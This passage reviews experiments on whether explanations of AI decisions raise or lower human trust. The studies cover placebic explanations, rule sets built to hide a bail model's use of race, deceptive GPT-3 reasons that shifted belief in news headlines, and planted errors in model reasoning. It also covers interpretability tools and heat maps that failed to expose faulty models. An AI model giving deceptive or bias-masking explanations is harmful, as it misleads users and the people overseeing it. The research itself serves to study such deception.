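The difference $T_{\text{empty}} - T_{\text{none}}$ is the effect on trust of getting any explanation at all, and $T_{\text{real}} - T_{\text{empty}}$ is the effect of its content. If an empty explanation raises trust and real content adds almost nothing, the increase comes mainly from the presence or fluency of the explanation.

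Other experimenters use false explanations. Kaur and colleagues, for example, showed data scientists rearranged SHAP and GAM plots. Such results are harder to interpret than those from empty explanations, because a false explanation has content. If it persuades people as well as a true one, they may have ignored the content, or they may have read it closely but been unable to tell that it was false.

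### Explanations with no information in them

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to comply with a request if it comes with a justification, even one that conveys no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested whether the same is true of software. Thirty people in a laboratory tried a prototype that gave nutritional recommendations. One group got no explanations, one got real ones, and one got "placebic" ones, which are worded like reasons but explain nothing. An invented example is "The system selected this meal by analysing your data".

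People reported similar trust with placebic and real explanations. Eiband and colleagues rightly drew only a tentative conclusion from this. With about ten people per group, a comparison of two groups reliably detects only differences well above one standard deviation, so the study could have missed it if real explanations produced considerably more trust.

Other experiments suggest that people do notice poor explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Some participants saw explanations that reflected the classifier, and others saw nonsensical ones. Neither kind raised the trust participants reported in any of the classifiers, and explanations lowered reported trust in the most accurate one. For the 76% classifier, the experimenters also measured whether participants changed their own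 answers after seeing its prediction. By that measure, trust was highest with the better explanations and mistrust was highest with the nonsensical ones.

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) studied explanations of an image classifier's decisions in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy*. Participants noticed when the explanations made little sense to a human, and this led them to underestimate how often the classifier was right.

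Even a plausible explanation can discourage people from following an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs in the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers. Some saw "bogus" explanations, designed to be plausible but unfaithful. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation, and participants tended to stick with their own intuition. The evidence that people trust an AI merely because it offers an explanation is therefore weak.

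### A biased model behind an acceptable explanation

An explanation can contain plenty of information and still hide what matters. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built explanations of this kind for a model that advises judges on bail. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and the rest some familiarity. The students marked which of the 37 facts about each defendant in a court dataset a model should and should not use. They most clearly rejected race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

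Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. Because the model was a set of if-then rules, the experimenters could show people exactly how it worked. One rule classed Black men who did not pay rent as risky. An algorithm generated three explanations of the model, each a different set of rules with nearly the same outputs as the model. The paper defines an explanation's fidelity as the share of cases on which it agrees with the model.

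In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Mention race and gender | Mention jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
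| Explanation with none of the four | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the facts people wanted | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

About ten people saw each set of rules, so one person's answer changes a percentage by about ten points. Even so, the gap between the rules that mention race and gender and those that do not is far too large to be due to chance.

These students judged the model by the rules they read, not by the mere presence of an explanation, and the reasons they gave mostly concerned race and gender. Those who saw the explanation that revealed the model's use of race and gender trusted the model about as little as those who saw the model itself. The other two explanations misled people because they did not match what the model computed and participants had no way to check. This happened even though everyone had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

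A misleading explanation can still have a high fidelity score, because facts about a defendant are correlated. Suppose a permitted feature $x_1$ always equals a forbidden feature $x_2$, and the model classes a defendant as risky when $x_2 \ge 0$. An explanation with the rule $x_1 \ge 0$ gives the same output as the model in every case, so its fidelity is 100%. But it is not faithful, because the model uses only $x_2$, which the explanation never mentions.

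Real features are only partly correlated, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved a more general result. Write $L(F,G)$ for the share of cases on which two sets of rules disagree. Let $B$ be the biased model, $E$ its most accurate explanation, and $B_+$ the model closest to $B$ that people would find acceptable, meaning that it uses the features they want and avoids the forbidden ones. Let $E_+$ be the best acceptable explanation of $B_+$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the extra disagreement that comes from requiring that explanation to be acceptable. Then

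$$L(E_+, B) \le L(E, B) + 2L(B_+, B) + \varepsilon$$

The bound holds because if two sets of rules differ on a case, any third set must differ from at least one of them. When other facts about a defendant reveal race, a model that doesn't use race can produce almost the same outputs, so $L(B_+,B)$ is small. If $\varepsilon$ is small too, an explanation that omits race agrees with the biased model almost as often as the most accurate explanation does.

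Letting people ask their own questions might expose the bias. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six students a tool that could show, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one said they would trust the model. Six people are too few to measure the benefit, but the result makes sense because asking about race reveals the difference in treatment directly.

### False reasons written by a language model

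The bail explanations misdescribed the model, but explanations can also make false claims about the world, as some did in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 589 Americans each rated 20 statements from news headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise the rating. About half of the participants saw only the verdict, and the others also saw a reason for it. Roughly half of the verdicts were wrong.

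An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), describes the materials. The experimenters had GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for each headline. They kept 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive reason. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive reason was that it had announced a nationwide bus tour for its "Abortion Without Apology" campaign.

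A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, slightly less than half in each case. No participants saw an empty reason, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having a reason from the effect of its content. The content probably mattered, because news of a bus tour would be relevant evidence if it were true, and readers could not tell from the text that it was false.

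Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive reasons were more persuasive than honest ones, because they changed ratings by 0.40 points more on true headlines and 0.29 more on false ones. The experimenters had not preregistered this comparison, and it doesn't account for how far each reader's first rating was from the AI's verdict. Suppose a reader rates a true headline 4, and any reason moves her a quarter of the way towards the AI's verdict, which is 5 for true and 1 for false. An honest reason raises her rating to 4.25, while a deceptive one lowers it to 3.25. The deceptive reason changes her rating three times as much without being any more persuasive. The same thing happens whenever people start out closer to the truth than to the falsehood, because the deceptive verdict is then further from where they started.

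The evidence that readers can protect themselves by checking the logic is also weak. When the AI deceptively called false headlines true, people believed them 0.35 points less if the reason did not logically support the verdict (p = .02), which suggests that they noticed the bad argument. But when the AI called true headlines false, invalid reasons also went with lower belief, by 0.31 points (p = .13), so they were, if anything, more persuasive than valid ones.

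People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation (p = .02). But they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed.

The 2024 version included a second group of participants who judged trivia. One of its printed examples treats the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the reply that black boxes are bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone persuaded by that reply was right.

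Comparing several explanations seems to make the poor ones easier to recognise. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being reporters choosing a headline with help from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Participants saw 11 kinds of response, including some in which the experimenters had told the model to give a false explanation. When they rated responses one at a time, trust did not differ significantly between the kinds (p = .60), and average ratings were close to 4 out of 5. When they then ranked responses against each other, they placed false explanations below genuine ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, take the ratings as a sign that stated trust does not reflect an explanation's quality.

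Ranking may exaggerate the difference, because it forces people to choose even when they barely have a preference. People seldom see several explanations of the same answer side by side, so the separate ratings are probably closer to ordinary use. Participants could judge only how plausible the explanations were, so something in the text must have led them to rank the false ones lower. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they only assumed the genuine explanations were faithful. Participants made no decision that depended on the AI being right, so the study measured only stated trust.

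### Errors planted in a chain of reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted faults in otherwise sound reasoning and asked people directly whether they could find any. The researchers took 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text, from a collection that labels the behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. For each scenario, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, wrote two versions of step-by-step reasoning, one ending in the verdict that matched the label and the other in the opposite verdict. Checkers confirmed that the original reasoning had none of the faults the researchers planned to insert.

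The experimenters then left the reasoning unchanged or edited a single step. An invented case shows how their rules work. A photograph shows a man picking up a wallet from an empty café table, and the text adds that he keeps the money. The sound reasoning describes the scene, observes that the wallet belongs to somebody else, and concludes that keeping the money is wrong. It can go wrong in three ways:

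- an omission deletes the step about the wallet belonging to somebody else and smooths over the gap;
- a contradiction changes that step so that the wallet belongs to the man, while the rest still treats it as another person's;
- a hallucination adds a detail that is not in the photograph or the text, such as the owner watching from the doorway.

Each of 800 people on Mechanical Turk saw one scenario with one chain of reasoning. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, and used seven-point scales to rate how far they agreed with the verdict and how willing they were to trust the system to make similar judgements.

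| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Trust, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 4.45 | 27% | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 3.72 | 48% | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 3.10 | 82% | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 3.02 | 78% | 1.43 |

People trusted the system more when it gave a right verdict with flawed reasoning than when it gave a wrong verdict with sound reasoning. Trust correlated strongly (0.82) with agreement with the verdict. Someone who has seen only one judgement from a system has good reason to doubt the system if that judgement seems wrong. But this makes trust a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning, and people who cannot judge the verdict for themselves lose their main way of deciding what to trust.

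Park and colleagues conclude that omissions leave trust largely unchanged. Average trust across right and wrong verdicts fell only from 3.23 to 2.86, although the drop was statistically significant. This average understates the effect on right verdicts, where omissions lowered trust by 0.73 points, more than half the drop caused by a contradiction. Omissions made no difference when the verdict was wrong because trust was already so low. The evidence that people often missed the omissions is stronger. Across both verdicts, they reported an error in 39% of chains with an omission, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with a hallucination.

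A missing step is harder to notice because nothing on the page shows that it is missing. Some readers may also have thought the step too obvious to state, in which case they had not overlooked a fault.

Participants who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as those who had read sound reasoning (3.23). Those who reported an error trusted it much less (1.99). Part of this difference comes from the verdict, since a wrong verdict lowered trust and made people more likely to report an error. When the reasoning was sound but the verdict was wrong, 27% of participants still reported an error. They may have inferred that reasoning with a wrong conclusion must contain an error, which is sensible even if they could not say where it was.

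The experimenters also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some chains and "clearly" or "definitely" in others. People reported errors in 50% of hedged chains, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust. The percentages appear to include chains with sound reasoning, because their average is close to the 48% for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% for the three flawed kinds. A confident tone may have made people report fewer errors in general, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. However, Park and colleagues found that tone had the largest effect on omissions, which suggests that it matters most when a fault is hard to see.

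In ordinary use, nobody asks people whether the reasoning contains an error, so they may catch fewer errors than they did in this study. Being asked may also have affected the trust ratings that followed, since someone who has just reported an error has a reason to give a low score.

Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common fault in the unedited reasoning of six recent AI models. When asked to check for the planted errors, the same models detected 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions.

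The wording of the question made a large difference to these automated checks. In a further test, an AI checker asked only whether the reasoning contained an error flagged 31% of chains with an omission and 20% of sound chains. When given definitions of the three kinds of fault, it flagged 79% of chains with an omission and still 20% of sound ones, which raised the ratio between the two rates from 1.6 to about 4. When told to look specifically for missing premises, it flagged 90% of chains with an omission but also half of the sound ones, so the ratio fell to 1.8. The human participants had answered only the general question, so the experiment does not show whether definitions would have helped them too.

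## Data scientists using interpretability tools

Most participants in the experiments so far could not examine the inner workings of the AI system they had to judge. Data scientists can inspect the training data, run the model on new inputs, and use software packages called interpretability tools to plot how the model uses each feature. Finding a model's faults is also part of their job, so if explanations help anyone notice that a model is wrong, they should help data scientists.

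Experimenters test this by planting faults in a model or its data and counting who notices.

### Faults in census data

Kaur and colleagues began their 2020 study by asking six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly goes wrong in their work. They then built six of these problems into an exercise and watched 11 people with machine learning experience work through it. Each person received a printed tutorial and a notebook (a document that combines code, text and plots) containing US census data from 1994, a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and one of two interpretability tools. Six people used a generalized additive model (GAM), whose curves are the model itself, and five used SHAP plots of a more complex model.

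The experimenters asked directly about each problem area, for example how age related to income. They marked answers leniently, giving credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any call for more testing.

| Problem | How it entered the exercise | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 10% of high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal workers appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
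| Redundant features | Education appeared twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours came in bands of 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Changes over time | A question asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | A question asked how to improve the model using explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

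Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average. This average overstates how much the tools helped, because the last two problems were not faults in the data. Anyone who knows that the economy has changed since 1994 can answer the question about time without looking at a plot. For the other four problems, the 11 participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections, an average of one each.

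The data scientists rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0 on a seven-point scale.

### The spike at age 38

Someone can read a plot correctly and still miss the fault behind it, as the replaced ages show. Data scientists often fill in missing values with the average. Here the experimenters filled in the average age, 38, only for people with high incomes, so an age of 38 became a clue that a person had a high income.

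Suppose the data cover 10,000 people, of whom 2,400 are high earners, and that 250 people are 38 years old, of whom 80, or 32%, are high earners. If the ages of 240 high earners of other ages are changed to 38, the data will contain 490 apparent 38-year-olds, of whom 320, or 65%, are high earners. A model trained on these data will predict a high income much more often at 38 than at 37 or 39, and its curve for age will have a spike there. If the test data contain the same error, the model will also look more accurate than it is.

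A plot that shows a spike in predicted income at age 38 is faithful, because the model does treat 38-year-olds differently. To find the fault, a reader has to ask why people would earn so much more at 38 than a year earlier or later. One GAM user noticed the spike but took this evidence about the model as evidence about income, writing, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

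Another participant did check the SHAP plot against average ages in the data, found that they agreed, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the averages came from the same altered data that had produced the spike, so they were bound to agree with the plot. Comparing the ages with another census, or counting how many people of each age the data contained, could have exposed the problem.

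Several participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One admitted that they did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed the developers had a reason for showing them. By contrast, two participants made little use of the tools, and one of them complained that different plots had different scales. Many of the other participants overlooked this and so misjudged how much each feature contributed.

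### Plots with the names rearranged

To find out whether people respond to what a plot shows or only to its presence, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. The survey used the same data, models and tools as before, but participants saw ready-made output because they could not run the notebook. About half saw the normal plots. The others saw plots on which the experimenters had rearranged the feature names so that the features contributing least to the predictions appeared most important.

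Participants who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the model was reasonable (p < .001). The content of the plots therefore mattered to them, as the content of a biased bail model's rules did to the law students who read them. GAM users reacted more than SHAP users, which suggests that they found it easier to see that something was wrong. GAM users also read the plots more accurately and with less mental effort, whether or not the names were in the right place.

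Their doubts seem to have affected only that rating. The experimenters found no significant difference in how ready participants thought the model was for deployment. 18.3% rated it as unready and 14.2% were neutral, which leaves about two-thirds who rated it as ready. Few people in any group wrote that they suspected a problem with the data, the model or the tool. One who did, after seeing a rearranged GAM, asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?"

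Participants' confidence that the explanations were reasonable did not differ significantly between the groups either. They seem to have blamed the model for the strange plots, when the plots themselves were false. This was sensible, since they had no way to check the plots, but it should have made them more reluctant to deploy the model. With about 100 people in each group, the survey could have missed a drop in deployment ratings of less than about 0.4 standard deviations.

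The reasons participants gave help explain the result. Most of those who favoured deployment relied on intuition from earlier projects, and one said the performance figures looked good. Rearranging the plots could not change these ratings because they did not depend on the plots. Others found a plausible explanation for what the plots showed. One participant with a rearranged SHAP plot listed a college education, a full-time private-sector job, marriage and race, and concluded that a high income made sense for such a person.

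Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists "over-trust and misuse interpretability tools". The study shows that many participants trusted the model more than its faults warranted. But everyone in both parts of the study had a tool, so the study cannot show that the tools raised trust. Participants might have been just as willing to deploy the model after seeing only its accuracy.

### What the scores mean

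The survey also asked participants what the axes of the plots represented. One axis of every plot shows a score. In both tools, a feature's score for a prediction like this is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability that the person is a high earner. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds. Someone with a 20% chance of a high income has odds of 1 to 4, and doubling them gives 1 to 2, or 33%. Someone with a 90% chance has odds of 9 to 1, and doubling them gives 18 to 1, or about 95%. The same score therefore raises the probability by about 13 percentage points for the first person and 5 for the second.

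| Description of the score axis | Plot for one prediction | Plot for one feature | Plot for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Many of the wrong answers about the score's unit described the score as the model's prediction or as the person's actual income class. This mistake matters little to someone who only wants to know which bar is longest, but it could lead someone to conclude from the spike at 38 that 38-year-olds really do earn more. Participants also expected too much of the tools. Some planned to use them to check automatically for social bias in the data, which neither tool can do.

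People with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately, and both experience and accurate reading went with lower deployment ratings. In the experimenters' statistical model, which they had not preregistered, answering all four plot-reading questions correctly instead of none lowered the rating by roughly one point out of seven. They describe experience as strongly correlated with lower confidence in the explanations and the model, but the correlations were −0.17 and −0.27, which account for only 3% and 7% of the variation. There were clear exceptions. A participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in age, while one with four years saw no red flags in a rearranged plot.

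### The same data without a tool

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added the missing comparison. They recruited 119 practitioners, who had worked with machine learning for 40 months on average, and assigned them to five groups of 22 to 25. All had a notebook with the census data, in which education still appeared twice and 10% of high earners still had a false age of 38. The groups differed in what else the notebook contained:

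- a model with no interpretability tool;
- a GAM with its plots;
- a more complex model with SHAP plots;
- Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, an interactive tool, with the GAM;
- Google's What-If Tool, also interactive, with the model explained by SHAP.

With the interactive tools, participants could filter the data, or change a person's details and see how the prediction changed.

Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One question showed a chart of each feature's contribution to a prediction, with the prediction removed, and asked what the model had predicted and why. Finding the right answer required adding up the positive and negative contributions. One wrong option gave the chart's largest negative bar as the reason, and another said the person must have a low income because they had never married.

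| Group | Minutes on the questions | Effort (1–7) | Hints used (out of 5) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| GAM plots | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| SHAP plots | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

People with static plots took about a fifth as long as those without a tool and answered fewer questions correctly. Interactive tools did not help. The study's summary reports a 17% loss of accuracy, but this is the difference in percentage points between 59% without a tool and an average of 42% across the four tools. People with tools therefore gave more than a quarter fewer right answers.

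The four groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%, only slightly better than guessing. Each question had five options, and the experimenters counted two of them as right, so random guesses would score 40% on average.

Participants without a tool also gave lower ratings for confidence in their own answers, confidence in the notebook, and whether the data and model were fit for real use. Their caution was appropriate, since the data contained planted faults. This is the best evidence in either study that interpretability tools raise unwarranted trust, but Kaur and colleagues report only average ratings and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

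The "no tool" group could still get explanations of the model. Its notebook included code that ranked the features by importance and code that calculated how predictions changed with each feature. It also linked to a package for explaining single predictions, and the hints could supply a missing chart. Participants had to plot the raw numbers themselves or find another way to analyse the model. The experiment therefore compares ready-made explanations with explanations that people have to work for.

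### Testing the satisficing explanation

Kaur and colleagues explain the 2024 results by satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough instead of searching for the best one. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people have too little time, information and mental capacity to weigh every option. On this account, readers see a plausible answer in a clear plot straight away, so they stop looking.

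The experimenters predicted that people with static plots would spend less time and effort, use fewer hints, score lower and choose plausible answers. All five predictions came true, but some are weak tests. Looking at a finished plot is quicker than writing the code to draw one, so the group without a tool would have taken longer even if everyone had thought equally hard. Times in that group also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 minutes around an average of 20.

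The kinds of answers people chose are a better test. The experimenters wrote two right options for each question, one of which also matched common assumptions. Of the three wrong options, two were plausible and one was not. The published scores and counts make it possible to work out how often each kind was chosen:

| Answer chosen | No tool | Static plots | Interactive tools | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
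| Right, not the obvious choice | 55% | 29% | 21% | 20% |
| Right and plausible | 4% | 14% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong but plausible | 35% | 42% | 43% | 40% |
| Wrong and implausible | 6% | 15% | 16% | 20% |

The four groups with tools chose plausible answers almost exactly 60% of the time. The satisficing account predicts that they would choose plausible answers more often than implausible ones, but random guessing would also produce 60%, because three of the five options were plausible. If people were settling for whatever seemed reasonable, most of their additional mistakes should have been plausible. Compared with the group without a tool, however, wrong but plausible answers rose by about 7 percentage points and implausible ones by more than 9. The answers from people using the interactive tools are hard to tell apart from guesses. Some of these participants may have given up on the question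 or never understood the tool.

The effort ratings also fit the account poorly. People with interactive tools reported more effort than those with static plots, and about as much as those with no tool, but they did no better than people with static plots. Kaur and colleagues had predicted that interactive tools would reduce effort and lead to more right answers. They later described the people using these tools as "surviving", meaning that the tools were so burdensome that people fell back on shortcuts. Several participants supported this by saying the tools were stressful or hard to navigate. But Kaur and colleagues now attribute the same low scores to too little effort in one case and too much in the other.

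All four groups with tools spent only three to five minutes on the questions, and they were much less likely to write code or read documentation than the group without a tool. Satisficing may be part of the reason, but the results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that people learn more about a model by analysing it themselves than by looking at someone else's plots. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving everyone finished plots and requiring half the participants to write their own analysis as well.

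It is also possible that less committed people gave up when they had no tool, leaving a more careful group. The experimenters supplied hints partly because they worried that people would drop out of that condition.

Participants who were less confident and more suspicious of errors tended to give more right answers, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.30 in size. Kaur and colleagues suggest that designers might therefore make tools a little harder to use, or draw attention to possible errors. But these correlations combine all five groups, and the people without a tool were both more accurate and less confident. That difference could produce the correlations even if doubt had no effect on accuracy within any group.

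One survey question gives the current year as 2022, so the experiment took place well before its publication. A practitioner in 2026 could ask a language model to write the plotting code. If participants without an interpretability tool benefited from writing that code themselves, working without a tool might no longer help.

### Faulty image classifiers

In the census studies, people had to interpret how a model used a few named features. Image classifiers have no such features, so their explanations are usually heat maps showing which pixels mattered. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these maps help people reject a faulty model.

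In one study, 54 people played the role of quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% of them had some machine learning experience. They saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a heat map, and then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The heat maps came from three feature attribution methods. The gradient method measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages this measurement over many noisy copies of the photograph, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one.

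One model was sound. Others had been trained on random labels, had lost the learned weights in their last layer, or were tested on breeds absent from their training data. Participants rejected these faulty models mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps.

The most revealing fault was a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that has no real connection to the task. The experimenters had given each breed its own background, with beagles always in a canyon and Great Pyrenees always in snow. A model can learn to recognise the canyon and ignore the beagle. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so such a model could still name the right breed, and the fault would not show in its predictions.

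| Heat map | Average rating of the sound model | Average rating of the background model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that people fail to identify defective models from attributions is too pessimistic for two of the three methods. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the faulty background model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the sound one, though some still recommended it. Most said that the map did not highlight what they expected. With Integrated Gradients, participants rated the faulty model no lower than the sound one.

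The heat maps may not be the only cause of the lower ratings. Participants could see the odd backgrounds in the photographs themselves, and no group judged the models without heat maps. As in the 2020 census study, the effect of having an explanation at all is therefore unknown.

A separate test, without participants, showed that some of the maps could not have revealed a fault however carefully people looked. Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. Several attribution methods, including Guided Backpropagation, still produced almost the same maps. These maps can look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects in the picture, but they do not accurately reflect what the network's upper layers compute.

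### Faults that nobody has named in advance

A tester who suspects that a model relies on backgrounds knows what to look for, but in practice the fault may be something nobody has thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this harder case, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

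They planted a signal in one class of training images. In the hand X-rays, for example, a hospital's tag appeared on every image from one age group. The other signals were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the signal's class $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(\text{model}(x + \text{signal}) = j \,\bigm|\, \text{model}(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

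They called a model spurious if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and signal.

When the experimenters knew about the tag and chose an X-ray that contained it, the heat maps usually highlighted it. On a scale where 1 means identical images, the maps' similarity to an ideal map was 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag in hand X-rays, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background. A blur has no distinct shape to highlight, so even someone who suspected it would get little help from the maps.

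The map can highlight the tag only on X-rays that have one. A practitioner who doesn't know that the model relies on the tag must therefore happen to choose an image that contains it, and then recognise that the highlighted area is irrelevant. The maps can also make a normal model look faulty. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to images given to a normal model, the maps often highlighted it even though the model did not rely on it.

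Two other kinds of explanation have the same limitation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as "hospital tag", but the user has to think of the concept and collect example images of it. Influence functions rank training images by how much they affected a prediction. They can show the user a series of tagged X-rays, but only if the user asks about a tagged one.

In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, the experimenters told only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5, and this time one group saw only the predictions.

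| Shown to participants | Uninformed: normal model | Uninformed: spurious model | Informed: normal model | Informed: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These are median ratings. Adebayo and colleagues stress that no uninformed group clearly rejected the spurious model, and that among informed participants only those shown TCAV explanations did. A rating of 3 is neutral, so a company that relied on these testers might well have sold the model.

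Explanations lowered uninformed participants' trust in the spurious model. Its median rating was 4 among those who saw only predictions and 3 among those given any of the three kinds of explanation. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model's rating stayed at 4, so these explanations did more than make participants generally sceptical. Influence functions lowered both ratings equally, so they did not help people tell the two models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, and a one-point difference could reflect a small change or a large one. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that explanations always make people more trusting.

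*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, gives a more optimistic view of the explanations themselves. It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown spurious correlations, and according to its title, some may be effective. Such a score can show that explanations of a faulty model differ from those of a sound one, but a practitioner usually has no sound copy to compare with and so may not notice the difference.

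## Clinicians and other professionals given explained advice

Data scientists know how models work but may know little about the subject a model deals with. Doctors and nurses usually know the subject but little about how models work. Their knowledge could protect them from a wrong recommendation, because they may already know the right answer or may notice that the AI's reasons are bad. An explanation can help only with noticing bad reasons, and only if they understand what it shows.

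### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with explanations they thought would reveal a bad model. Their randomized study, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, included 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. Participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways).

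The clinicians were right 73% of the time on two cases without AI. Six more cases came with an AI model's predictions. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), the model was systematically biased in three of those six. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

The experimenters gave 231 clinicians only the model's predictions. The other 226 also saw a heat map of the part of the X-ray that the model relied on. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account by Malcom and Smith, describes heat maps that highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points.

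| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

A fall of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician over the nine judgements each made with a biased model. Most of the fall came from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients did not have. The heat maps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points, about a fifth.

The heat maps did not prevent the fall in clinicians' accuracy, but there is no sign that they made it worse. Later writers sometimes leave out the second point. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), for example, cites the 9.1-point fall in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency, without mentioning that accuracy fell further when clinicians saw no explanation.

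Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice the misplaced highlights and stop relying on the model. That required clinicians to know that the heat map showed what the model relied on, see that the highlighted area was irrelevant to the disease, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. The testers who judged dog classifiers for Adebayo and colleagues often did something similar when a classifier relied on backgrounds, but most of them had machine learning experience and judging the model was their only task. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of clinician might have understood the explanations better.

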